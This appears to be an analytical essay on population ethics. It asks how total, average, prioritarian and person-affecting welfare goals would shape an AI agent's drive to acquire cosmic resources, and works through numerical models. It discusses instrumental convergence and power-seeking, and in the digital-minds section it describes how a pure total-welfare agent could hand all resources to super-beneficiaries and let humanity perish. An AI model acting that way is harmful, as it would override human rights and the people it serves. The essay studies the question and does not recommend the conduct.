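# How total, average, prioritarian and person-affecting welfare goals differ in their appetite for resources

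## What a welfare goal is and how to measure its appetite for resources

A welfare goal is an objective that ranks outcomes only by how well lives go for those who live them. Knowledge, beauty and justice count only so far as they make somebody's life better. Philosophers study these objectives in population ethics, the field that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, come to exist. In that field, "people" means any beings whose lives can go well or badly, which may include animals and digital minds. The subject becomes practical if designers build a capable AI agent and tell it to promote welfare, because the agent must decide how much matter and energy to gather, and how fast.

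A goal's resource appetite is how much the highest value an agent can achieve under that goal keeps rising as the agent controls more resources. Its reach is the volume of space an agent with that goal has reason to acquire, and its haste is how much the agent would sacrifice or risk to acquire resources sooner. A goal with a large reach but little haste might justify settling billions of galaxies while giving almost no reason to hurry.

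### Why a benevolent agent has reason to acquire resources

An agent can advance almost any open-ended goal further with more matter, energy and computing power. A machine that proves theorems can use more processors, and one that makes paperclips can use more steel. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this observation into the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some means serve so many different ends that many intelligent agents are likely to seek them, whatever they ultimately care about. An agent that cares only about welfare also has reason to want more resources, because they can feed and heal people, lengthen their lives, and support lives that would otherwise never begin. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares address the resulting worry that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm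 through the side effects of pursuing it.

The implications of the instrumental convergence thesis are disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue power, and from the much stronger claim that it will do so to a catastrophic degree. He points out that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is a good objection to forecasts of behaviour. It has less force when the question is about the goals themselves, and how much further resources would help an agent that cared only about welfare. Such an agent would also lack some of Thorstad's scruples, since it would count the harm to the bank's customers but would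 not value fairness for its own sake.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis but still finds limits to it. He proves that no notion of power can rank all the options an agent might face unless we know something about its final goals. He argues that the thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could settle other galaxies would presumably be one of those. Even then, the prediction that it will want resources is not very informative, because how many it wants and what it would give up to get them depend on its goal.

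### Four families of welfare goal

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare. Prioritarianism also adds across people, but gives a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is. On the average view, the value of an outcome is total welfare divided by the number of people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, usually someone who already exists or will exist whatever the agent does.

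Let w be the welfare of one person over a whole life. In the notation of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024), the total view adds up w, prioritarianism adds up f(w), where f is a function that rises more and more slowly, and the average view divides the sum of w by the number of people, N. A close relative of the total view subtracts a constant, called the critical level, from each w before adding, so a new life counts as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds that level. Person-affecting views vary more. The simplest adds up w only for people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose.

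N covers everyone who ever lives, past and future, so the average view concerns the average across all those lives, not just among people alive at some moment. The total view needs a zero point on the welfare scale, and Greaves's *Population axiology* explains that philosophers usually place it at the threshold where a life becomes worth living. Moving the zero point changes when adding people counts as an improvement on the total view, but not on the average view. The paper also surveys impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking can satisfy every principle on some list of very compelling ones, so any welfare goal a designer chooses will face serious objections.

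### A small model of lives and resources

Comparing the goals numerically requires an assumption about how a life's welfare depends on its resources. Suppose an agent divides R units of resource among lives, and a life given r units has welfare ln r, the natural logarithm of r. A life on 1 unit then has welfare zero, the threshold of being worth living, and a life on less has negative welfare. Each tenfold increase in resources adds 2.3, so a life on 10 units has welfare 2.3 and one on 100 units has 4.6.

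This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much a galaxy would benefit a person. Using a logarithm means assuming that more resources always help and that they help less and less, and either assumption could fail on a cosmic scale. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives reasons on both sides. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of far more modest means. Yet advanced technology might convert resources into vastly longer lives and greater mental powers, and it is unclear whether the gains from those would ever have to fall off sharply. The economist Charles I. Jones, who modelled the trade-off between AI-driven growth and the risk of extinction, found that a logarithmic curve can justify about a 1-in-3 chance of extinction for large gains in consumption, whereas curves with a ceiling justify far less. Any result that depends on the logarithm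 therefore needs checking against another curve.

Physics limits R. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, a signal that leaves Earth today at the speed of light can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region within that distance the affectable universe; this report also uses "accessible universe" for it. He calculates that it holds about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. With a world population of 8.2 billion (United Nations, 2024), that is roughly 2.5 galaxies, or at least a hundred billion stars, per person.

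The figure of 20 billion galaxies is an upper limit. Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, or about 20 million galaxies. Other civilisations may have taken some of the reachable galaxies. The figure also depends on the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that the limits may not hold if physicists replace it with one in which expansion does not accelerate. On the standard model, the reachable region shrinks by about three galaxies a year, which is one part in 5 billion, so losing 1% takes 50 million years.

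### The gamble test and the delay test

The gamble test measures an agent's appetite for resources. The agent holds one galaxy for certain. It can keep that galaxy or take a gamble that yields all the accessible galaxies if it succeeds and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. The measure of its appetite is the highest chance of losing everything that it would accept.

Let V₁ be the best value the goal can attain with one galaxy, V₂ the best with all of them, and zero the value of losing everything. Gambling one galaxy for all of them is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing is no more than 1 − V₁/V₂. If all the galaxies together are worth twice as much as one, the agent accepts up to a 50% chance of losing. If they are worth no more than one galaxy, it accepts no risk.

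The test scores losing everything as zero, the natural score when nobody lives any further life. In the model, ln r falls towards minus infinity as r approaches 0, which would make any risk of losing everything intolerable, but that limit describes people living on next to nothing. The zero is awkward for the average view, because a world with nobody in it has no average welfare; Tarsney and Thomas set such worlds aside for that reason. The test also assumes that the agent maximises expected value, which is standard in the literature on AI agents, though Tarsney acknowledges that it is a substantive assumption.

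The delay test measures haste by how many years an agent would wait to reduce its risk of failure by one percentage point. A longer acceptable wait means less haste. The trade comes from Bostrom, who argued that on the total view a one-point reduction is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Suppose the chance of success is 80% if the agent starts now and 81% if it waits. Waiting is then worthwhile until the value of success has dropped by about 1.2%, at which point 81% of the reduced value equals 80% of the original. How long that drop takes depends on what the goal loses through waiting, which is distant galaxies for some goals and people for others.

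### Where the goals agree and where they part

When the set of people is fixed, the total, average and person-affecting goals rank all outcomes identically. Suppose two people exist whatever the agent does. Under plan A, one gets 1 unit of resource and the other gets 100. Under plan B, each gets 9 units, because moving resources from one to the other wastes most of them. In the model, plan A gives welfare of 0 and 4.6, and plan B gives 2.2 to each person. Plan A therefore has the higher total (4.6 against 4.4) and the higher average (2.3 against 2.2). It also ranks higher under a person-affecting goal, which is based on the same totals because both people exist under either plan.

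The same result holds for any fixed number of people, N. The average is then the total divided by a constant, and dividing every score by the same positive number changes neither their order nor the ratio V₁/V₂, so the three goals also give the same answer to the gamble test. The introductory text *Population Ethics* observes that, with a fixed population, the requirement that an outcome be better for someone amounts only to the claim that welfare is the sole value. That claim does not settle how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, so the equivalence holds for person-affecting goals that add up gains and losses, but not necessarily for others.

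Prioritarians can disagree even here. If f takes the square root of each person's welfare, plan A scores 2.1 and plan B, the equal plan, scores 3.0 despite the waste. Without waste, an equal split of a given stock of resources among a fixed set of people is best under all four goals in the model.

The agreement ends once the agent can create minds. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people, each with welfare 1. An agent can change nothing, raise everyone's welfare to 2, or create new people with welfare 1.5. The scores below are for a trillion new people, with nobody else existing anywhere.

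| Option | Total | Prioritarian (square root) | Average | Person-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 10 billion | 10 billion | 1 | 10 billion |
| Raise everyone to 2 | 20 billion | 14 billion | 2 | 20 billion |
| Create a trillion people at 1.5 | 1,510 billion | 1,235 billion | 1.495 | 10 billion |

On the total and prioritarian views, creating people is much better. Creating people cannot raise the average above 1.5, however many are added, so the average view favours raising everyone to 2. The person-affecting view also favours this, because it counts the new people as adding nothing.

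A trillion lives would need far more resources than the modest improvement for the 10 billion, but the disagreement remains when both options have the same budget. In the model, raising one person from welfare 1 to welfare 2 takes 4.7 units. The same 4.7 units would support slightly more than one new life at welfare 1.5. On the total view, the improvement is a gain of 1 and the new life is a gain of about 1.6.

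Death separates the goals less directly. If nobody new were ever born, an early death would lower one person's lifetime welfare, and the loss would be the same under the total, average and person-affecting goals. In practice, new people are born and enjoy what the dead have missed. If the settlement of space began a century late, the delay would put about one part in 50 million of the accessible galaxies out of reach, at Ord's rate of shrinkage. On the total view that is nearly the whole loss, since later people can fill the places of those who died. But almost none of the 8.2 billion people now alive would live to benefit, unless medicine can halt ageing, so under a goal that counts only them, nearly all the potential gain would be lost. Bostrom concluded that when speed and safety conflict, an agent with a total goal should always choose safety, whereas one with a person-affecting goal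 has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age first.

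## Total welfare goals: every extra mind adds value

On the total view, a happy life is good, and a world with more good in it is better. We can therefore improve the world either by making people's lives go better or by creating more lives that go well. In an example from *Population Ethics*, 100 people at welfare 10 are exactly as good as 200 people at welfare 5. Parents make the world better by having a child who lives a happy life, even if nobody else benefits.

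Many people do not believe that every extra mind adds value. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) imagines a couple who would neither gain nor lose by having a child, and who decide against it for some unimportant reason. Few of us would say they did anything wrong, yet on the total view they passed up a chance to make the world better. A defender of the total view can reply that parents have no duty to bring about the best outcome they can. That reply works for people, but not for an agent whose only instruction is to maximise welfare.

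A second argument for the total view is that people whom a choice does not affect should not influence it. Whether the ancient Egyptians lived well seems irrelevant to whether a couple today should have a child. On the average view it is relevant, because the happier the Egyptians were, the happier the child must be to raise the average. Jeff McMahan made this objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* explains that the simplest way to avoid all such problems is full separability, the principle that people who exist in two outcomes, with the same welfare in both, never affect how those outcomes rank. Only additive views (the total view, its critical-level relatives and prioritarianism) satisfy this principle along with four other conditions: it does not matter who has which level of welfare, any two outcomes are comparable, a gain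 for someone at no one's expense is an improvement, and tiny changes in welfare never cause jumps in the ranking. The paper grants that some departures from separability are less troubling than the Egyptian one.

Under separability, the people in one galaxy contribute the same value however many people live elsewhere, so the last galaxy an agent settles is worth as much as the first.

### Why value rises in proportion to resources

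In the model, an agent with R units of resource that gives r units to each life can support R/r lives, each with welfare ln r. Total welfare is therefore (R/r) ln r. If R is 100, one person with all of it has welfare 4.6. Ten people with 10 units each have a total of 23, and 37 people with about 2.7 units each have a total of 36.8. Adding more people lowers the total, which reaches zero at 100 people with 1 unit each.

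Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives ln r = 1, so the best share is r = e, or about 2.72 units per person. Each life then has welfare 1, and total welfare is R/e, or about 0.37 per unit of resource. Giving one more unit to somebody who already has r adds about 1/r of welfare, while spending it on new lives with the same share adds (ln r)/r. Enriching people therefore adds more welfare than creating them until each person's welfare reaches 1, after which creating people adds more.

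Doubling R doubles the number of lives and leaves each of them unchanged, so the total value also doubles. In the gamble test, one galaxy is worth a 20-billionth as much as all the accessible galaxies, so the agent would accept up to a 99.999999995% chance of losing everything.

This result does not depend on the logarithm. Suppose instead that welfare is 1 − 1/r, so that no life can reach welfare 1. The best share is then 2 units, which gives each life a welfare of 0.5 and a total of R/4. The total is still proportional to R, so it has no upper limit even though each life's welfare does. Schmidt (2020) gives the general reason in *Resources and the acceptability of the Repugnant Conclusion*. Returns diminish as one person gets more, but each new person starts with very little, so the next unit is worth a lot to them.

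Value would not be proportional to resources if larger minds always produced more welfare per unit of resource than smaller ones. The agent would then put everything into a single giant mind, and value would rise faster than resources. Practical effects such as gains from specialisation and trade could also break proportionality at some scales. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025; second essay co-written with Fin Moorhouse) allows for this but still treats total utilitarianism as approximately linear in resources at large scales, because one very large region of the universe is much like another.

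### The Repugnant Conclusion as a question about dividing resources

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion: for any world A in which everyone has an excellent life, there is a better world Z with enough people whose lives are all barely worth living. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) uses an example in which A has ten billion people.

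We can reach the same conclusion without assuming the total view. Schmidt sets out three premises: adding a person whose life is worth living, at no cost to anyone, makes a world better; spreading the same total welfare more equally among the same number of people does not make it worse; and if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. If we start with A, add one person whose life is barely worth living, and then spread the total welfare equally, the new world is better than A, with one more person and a slightly lower standard of living. Repeating this enough times leads to Z.

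The usual statement of the problem omits the resources the two populations need. Schmidt argues that this omission misleads our intuitions, because Z needs far more resources than A. The model can quantify his argument. In the table, each person in A has 100 units and each person in Z has 1.01.

| World | Resources (units) | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 4.6 | 46 billion |
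| Z | 4.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 0.01 | 47 billion |
| A's resources, Z's population | 1 trillion | 4.7 trillion | −1.5 | −7.3 trillion |
| Z's resources, A's population | 4.7 trillion | 10 billion | 6.2 | 62 billion |
| Z's resources, best division | 4.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 1 | 1.7 trillion |

Z has slightly more total welfare than A, but only because it has nearly five times the resources. If Z's population had to live on A's resources, their welfare would be below zero. Z's resources could also produce more welfare if the population stayed at ten billion, and much more if they were divided well. On Schmidt's account, Z seems repugnant because it wastes resources, and our intuition is right about the waste, but we are mistaken if we infer that Z is worse than A.

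This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that an agent with a total goal that could choose freely would never build Z. It would not build A either, because the model's best plan for A's trillion units is 368 billion people at welfare 1, a population 37 times as large as A's, with modest lives instead of excellent ones. Schmidt has a strong intuition, which he calls "More of Both", that as a world gains resources it should raise both its population and its standard of living. A total goal conflicts with this intuition in the model, because all the additional resources go to additional people and the standard of living stays the same.

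How low that standard is depends on the welfare curve. The economist Partha Dasgupta studied the same optimisation as the Genesis Problem, in which an outside observer chooses how many people should share a world's output. As Maskin summarises the result in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, if the curve bends sharply enough, the best population is large and its members' welfare is only just above zero. Giving each person much more than the zero-welfare level of resources would add little to their welfare and greatly reduce the number of people. For example, welfare in the model could be (1 − 1/rᵏ)/k, a curve that approaches the logarithm as k shrinks towards zero and bends more sharply as k grows. Welfare per life at the best population is then 1/(1 + k), which is 0.5 when k is 1 and 0.1 when k is 9.

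That 0.1 is less bleak than it looks, because when k is 9, no amount of resources can lift a life above 0.11. These people have 90% of the welfare that anyone could have. Dasgupta replies to Parfit that once we have fixed the zero point, we should accept that a life at any standard above it is good. Budolfson and Spears go further. They use a series of formal proofs to argue that no plausible view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, and that philosophers should therefore stop using it to disqualify theories.

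### Raising the bar for a new life

Maskin finds Dasgupta's logic unassailable but thinks Parfit may have a point in one narrow case, when the person choosing the population is a parent rather than an observer. Parents want their children's lives to be really good, not merely worth living, so they might have a child only if its welfare would exceed some critical level, c.

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed this view within economics in 1984. In the model, the agent now maximises (R/r)(ln r − c), where c is the critical level. The best share per person is e^(1+c), which gives each life welfare 1 + c and a total value of R/e^(1+c). If c is 1, each person gets 7.4 units and has welfare 2, and if c is 2, each gets 20 units and has welfare 3. Raising c by one point divides both the population and the value by e.

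But the value is still proportional to R, so the answer to the gamble test is the same whatever the critical level c is. Setting a high critical level to restrain an agent would lead it to create fewer and richer people, but it would be just as eager for galaxies. The exception is a level so high that no possible life exceeds it, such as 1 on the curve 1 − 1/r. The agent would then have no reason to create anyone.

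Broome argues that there must be a critical level, a level of welfare at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. It is implausible that adding someone to a population would be an improvement at every level of welfare, however miserable, or would make things worse at every level, however blissful. If all outcomes are comparable, there must be a level at which it makes no difference. There cannot be two such levels, because the outcomes with the person at the higher and the lower level would then be equally good, although the first is better for that person and worse for nobody. This argument allows the critical level to vary with the existing population, as it does on the average view. Blackorby and Donaldson's innovation was to hold it constant.

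Broome still rejects the critical-level view because he thinks no choice of level is acceptable. If the level is below a very good life, existing people ought to make sacrifices to bring extra people into being. If it is above a modestly good life, they ought to make sacrifices to prevent modestly good lives. The view also has a nastier problem, which *Population Ethics* calls an especially appalling version of the "sadistic conclusion". If the critical level c is 2, adding one person in agony, at welfare −10, counts as −12, while adding 13 people at welfare 1 counts as −13, so the agent would add the person in agony.

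Broome considers giving up the assumption that all outcomes are comparable and replacing the critical level with a critical band. One outcome is then better than another only if it is better for every critical level in the band. This does not curb the agent's appetite for resources either, as long as some attainable life lies above the top of the band, because doubling the number of those lives is an improvement for every level in the band. If the band has no top, no new life ever counts as an improvement, and the agent has no reason to acquire resources to create people.

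### Counting the potential lives

The number of lives a region of space could support depends mostly on whether those lives are biological. Bostrom estimated both cases for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed it has 10¹³ stars, so if an average star can sustain 10¹⁰ biological people, the supercluster could support 10²³.

For digital minds, he assumed that with advanced nanotechnology a planet-sized computer could use a star's output to perform 10⁴² operations per second. A typical estimate of the human brain's processing power is 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and he argued that simulating a convincing environment would not add much. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ in the supercluster. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second.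 For biological humans, the loss is more than 10¹³ potential lives a second.

Bostrom meant these as conservative numbers. He set aside a published estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century because it assumed that a civilisation could put all wasted entropy to use. He also limited his estimate to one supercluster because another civilisation is more likely to have settled part of a larger region. Applying his figures to Ord's 10²¹ to 10²³ accessible stars gives between 10⁴⁶ and 10⁴⁸ digital minds alive at once, or between 10³¹ and 10³³ biological people.

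The weakest assumption is surely that simulated minds would have welfare at all. If they would, a single star could support a hundred times as many simulated people as the entire supercluster could support biologically. The exact numbers matter much less than whether the assumption holds, because, as Bostrom says, the point is only that they are huge.

His argument works equally well whether a good life consists of pleasure, relationships, character or appreciation of beauty. It does require that one person's welfare not count for less because many others are also happy, although it is enough if some significant part of what makes an outcome good adds up in this way. Tarsney and Thomas make the more general point that additive views tend to give great importance to large changes in population size, and hence to humanity's long-term survival.

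### What happens to the people who already exist

Under a total goal, existing people have no special claim on resources. In the model, cutting one person's share from 100 units to 2.7 lowers their welfare by 3.6 points and frees enough to support about 36 new people at a welfare of 1 each. This holds even if the new people are ordinary humans.

Minds that use resources more efficiently make matters worse for humans. Suppose a digital mind gets as much welfare from one unit of resources as a human gets from two. The best use of 100 units is then about 74 digital minds with a total welfare of 74, twice what any human population could achieve. Digital minds would get more welfare than a human from any given share of resources, so the best plan includes no humans. In the model, any efficiency advantage has this effect.

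The advantage might be substantial. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and describes nine ways digital minds could qualify. Some involve how little it takes to create and sustain them, since software is quick to copy and a digital mind needs no housing or medicine. Digital minds could also have more experiences in the same time. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

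Shulman and Bostrom also think that digital minds could be happier than humans can be. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating affects those chances nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, an imbalance that an engineer could correct in a digital mind. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, an engineer could also design a mind whose desires are easy to satisfy, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

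The ideal size for a mind is an open question. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly with size than the resources needed to build it, the best plan is a vast number of tiny minds, and if welfare grows faster, the best plan is a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were optimal.

These possibilities revive an old objection to utilitarianism. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Parfit answered that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, but that a large enough population has the same effect. Digital minds may make both such lives and such populations possible. Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that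 we should transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful. They do not recommend this, and they point out that many ethical theories would forbid it, for instance because it violates people's rights to their possessions. An agent with a pure total welfare goal would not be bound by such constraints.

Sparing humanity would reduce total welfare by only a very small proportion. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99% and leaving 0.01% for humans. The second policy is about 99.99% as good as the first on the total view, and ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything, since 0.01% of the accessible universe is 2 million galaxies. But that 0.01% could also support at least 10⁴² digital minds on Bostrom's figures, and a strict maximiser would not give it up without getting something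 in return. The compromise would therefore have to come from bargaining, from doubt about the total view, or from some other value in the agent's goal.

### Nearly everything, put to one use

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how easy it would be for humanity to reach a "mostly-great future", one with at least half the value of the best future it could feasibly achieve. They argue that this would be very hard on views on which value is linear in resources, for two separate reasons.

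Under a total welfare goal, value is proportional to resources, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

The resources must also go to a very specific use. If each region's value is independent of what happens elsewhere, some arrangement of matter and energy yields more value per unit than any other, and the best future repeats it as many times as possible. It might be a planet that lasts for aeons, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best arrangements are probably far better than almost all others. If so, a universe full of free and happy people could still fall far short of the best future. An agent that controlled every accessible galaxy but ran minds a tenth as efficient as the best ones would achieve no more than one that used 2 billion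 galaxies perfectly.

The model on its own implies a wider target. An agent that gave each life 10 units instead of the optimal 2.7 would still get 63% of the maximum, although one that gave each life 100 units would get only 13%. The case for a narrower target depends on how widely possible minds differ, and the evidence for that is indirect. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that a few extreme cases dominate the distributions of wealth, city size and scientific citations. They also cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But those ratings compare experiences within one human life, so they don't show how much welfare a joule of energy could produce in a mind nobody has designed yet. Their better argument is that if there is even some chance that the best uses are vastly better than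 the rest, those uses dominate the expected value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also raise a possible exception to linearity. A total utilitarian might care most about maximising the chance of creating infinite value, if physics allows it. The agent would try the most promising methods first, so each additional galaxy would add less to the chance of success than the one before. They reply that the future would still have to be directed at something very specific and unusual. And if infinite value turned out to be possible, on some ways of comparing infinities the agent would want to produce as much of it as it could, so its appetite for resources would be linear again.

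## Prioritarian goals: extra weight for the worse off

A prioritarian goal adds up f(w) across people, where w is a person's lifetime welfare and f is increasing and concave, so it always rises but less and less steeply. A unit of welfare therefore counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Each choice of f gives a different version of the view.

On every prioritarian view, an outcome improves when a better-off person loses some welfare, a worse-off person gains the same amount and the gap between them shrinks (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, 2025). On the total view, such a transfer makes the outcome neither better nor worse, because the sum of welfare is unchanged.

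Priority for the worse off is separate from the fact that a rich person gains less from an extra unit of resource, though the two are easily confused. In the model, going from 1 unit to 10 adds 2.3 to a person's welfare, and so does going from 10 units to 100. A total goal already accounts for the second gain taking ten times as much resource. A prioritarian goal also gives the second gain less weight, even though both gains add the same amount of welfare. If f is the square root, the first gain is worth 1.5 and the second 0.6. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit points out that diminishing returns from resources are an empirical generalisation with exceptions, whereas priority for the worse off is a moral claim without exceptions.

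Parfit's main example, taken from Thomas Nagel, is a parent with a healthy child and a disabled one. If the family moves to the city, the healthy child's welfare will be 20 and the disabled child's 10; if it moves to the suburbs, 25 and 9. The total view favours the suburbs by 34 to 30. Prioritarians can favour the city only if they give the worse-off child a lot of priority. Adding the square roots of the children's welfare still favours the suburbs, by 8.0 to 7.6, while adding −1/w for each child, where w is welfare, narrowly favours the city. Parfit offers no formula and says we must use our judgement.

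Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is distinct from the total view. If we relabel f(w) as "welfare", the prioritarian sum becomes a total. For example, an agent that adds up the square root of ln r makes the same choices as a total agent that believes welfare is the square root of ln r. Prioritarians reply that we should settle how well off people are before asking how much their gains matter. That seems right, but a designer who is unsure how welfare depends on resources could not tell from an agent's choices alone which of the two goals it had.

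### Why the worse off might have a stronger claim

Parfit thinks that many people who favour the disabled child may be giving priority to the worse off, even though they would say they care about equality. Suppose a disaster blinds everyone who can see. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that the disaster is an improvement in one respect, although it helps nobody. Prioritarians need not accept this, because they care how badly off people are, not how they compare with others. Parfit compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them.

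Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, starts from the claim each person has, between any two outcomes, to the one in which they would be better off. If five points of welfare could be moved from a better-off person to a worse-off one, both would have five points at stake. If their levels of welfare affect the strength of their claims at all, the worse-off person has the stronger claim. Adler concedes that one could reasonably deny that levels matter, in which case the two claims balance, as they do on the total view.

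Prioritarianism runs into difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people gets welfare 80 and which gets 20, so each has an expected welfare of 50. If f is the square root, a prioritarian agent that maximises expected value would cancel the toss and give each person 46 for certain, although both have better prospects with the toss. Prioritarians can avoid this by applying f to each person's expected welfare instead, but the agent may then choose a gamble even when it ranks every possible result below an outcome it could have had for certain. The Stanford entry shows that any view that favours equalising transfers has one of these two problems, provided that a person's prospects are as good as their expected welfare.

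### Priority reduces appetite only if the population is fixed

Suppose a fixed group shares its resources equally, and each person's share grows from 10 units to 10,000. Welfare per person rises from 2.3 to 9.2, so the value of the outcome quadruples under a total goal. Under a prioritarian goal that takes the square root of each person's welfare, it only doubles. With f(w) = 1 − e^(−w), which can never exceed 1, it rises by just 11%. Giving priority to the worse off therefore makes value level off sooner and makes an agent more cautious in the gamble test.

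This changes when new lives count. With the square root, R/r lives on r units each have a total value of (R/r)√(ln r), which is highest when r is e^0.5, or about 1.65 units. At that level, each life has welfare 0.5, and the total value is about 0.43R. Value is still proportional to resources, so a prioritarian agent has as much reason as a total agent to settle the last galaxy.

With 100 units of resources, the total view's best plan is 37 people at welfare 1, while the prioritarian plan is 61 people at welfare 0.5. The prioritarian plan has about 1.65 times as many people but 18% less total welfare. It favors a larger population because prioritarianism gives the most weight to the first units of a person's welfare, and each additional person adds more of those units.

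Stronger priority for the worse off leads the agent to create even more people at lower welfare. If f(w) is w to the power 0.1, the agent creates 90 people at welfare 0.1. Putting an upper limit on f doesn't curb the agent's appetite for resources either. If f(w) is 1 − e^(−w), it equals 1 − 1/r in the model, the same capped curve used earlier for the total goal. The best plan is again to spend 2 units per life, for a total value of R/4. This value keeps growing with R because the cap limits how much each person can add, not how many people the agent can create.

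### The zero point of f

Adding a constant to f doesn't change how outcomes rank when the population is fixed. If ten people exist whatever the agent does, using √w + 1 instead of √w adds 10 to the score of every outcome. When the population can vary, the constant becomes a bonus for each life created, or a penalty if it is negative. The table shows the best use of 100 units for three versions of f that rank outcomes identically for any fixed population.

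| f(w) | People created | Welfare of each | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| √w + 1 | 87 | 0.13 | 119 |
| √w | 61 | 0.5 | 43 |
| √w − 1 | 15 | 1.87 | 5.7 |

A designer could therefore test an agent on any number of choices about existing people without learning how many new people it would create. By convention, f(0) is usually set to 0, so that a life that is only just not worth living adds nothing. But some versions of f, such as the curve −1/w that favoured the city, cannot meet this condition. That curve gives every life a negative score, however good, so an agent using it would never create anyone. Adding a constant fixes this for very good lives, but the curve falls without limit as welfare approaches zero, so some lives worth living will always count as making things worse.

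The square root has a different defect. It works only if every life is worth living, because negative numbers have no real square root and the curve is so steep at zero that no concave function can continue it below. The function 1 − e^(−w) at least covers both good and bad lives. Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, concludes that the simplest form of prioritarianism is untenable when populations vary, though he finds some revised forms more promising.

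The last row of the table is a critical-level view, on which each life contributes f(w) − f(c). The critical level, c, is 1 in the table. As on the total view, raising c produces fewer and richer people but leaves value proportional to resources.

### A worse Repugnant Conclusion

Holtug (2007), in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, accepts that prioritarianism implies what he calls the super-repugnant conclusion. This is a more extreme version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which the vast population can be better even if it has less total welfare.

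On the total view, world Z, where everyone has welfare 0.01, is better than world A, where ten billion people have welfare 4.6, only if Z has more than 4.6 trillion people. If we instead sum the square roots of people's welfare, Z needs only about 215 billion people, whose total welfare is less than a twentieth of A's. Schmidt's defence, that Z needs far more resources than A, does not apply here because this Z uses about a fifth of A's resources. The square root exaggerates the problem because it is so steep near zero, but if we use 1 − e^(−w) for each person's welfare w, Z still needs only a trillion people and about the same resources as A.

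Prioritarians could try to avoid this by saying nothing about worlds with different populations. Parfit came to think that prioritarian principles do not apply when different people would exist. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, argues that this restriction does not avoid the problem. If a person at welfare 1 is added to a world with one person at welfare 100, the world has not become worse, because the newcomer's life is worth living and nobody loses. A prioritarian would then prefer both people to have 49, since this helps the worse-off person a great deal and lowers total welfare only slightly. It follows that one person at 100 is not better than two people at 49, although the two have less total welfare and the original person is much worse off.

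Egalitarians can reject the first step because the newcomer introduces inequality, but prioritarians cannot, since they care only about absolute levels. A critical level above 1 blocks this example, but Francis shows that the argument works just as well when the newcomer has an excellent life. If someone at welfare 100 is added to someone at 1,001, a prioritarian would presumably prefer both to have 500.

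Another repair gives priority only to people who exist in both outcomes and counts everyone else's welfare without extra weight. Holtug shows that this can produce a cycle in which B is at least as good as A, C is at least as good as B, but A is better than C. This happens because the same person's welfare gets extra weight in some comparisons but not in others. An agent with this goal might have no best option.

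Holtug once thought that these problems made the total view more plausible than prioritarianism for questions of population, but he changed his mind, mainly because of how the two views treat misery. Both imply that enough lives barely worth not living would be worse than ten billion lives of extreme misery, but prioritarianism requires many more of the mildly bad lives. If the extremely miserable lives have welfare −4.6 and the mildly bad ones −0.01, the total view requires 4.6 trillion mildly bad lives, while a prioritarian view that values a life at 1 − e^(−w), where w is its welfare, requires nearly 100 trillion.

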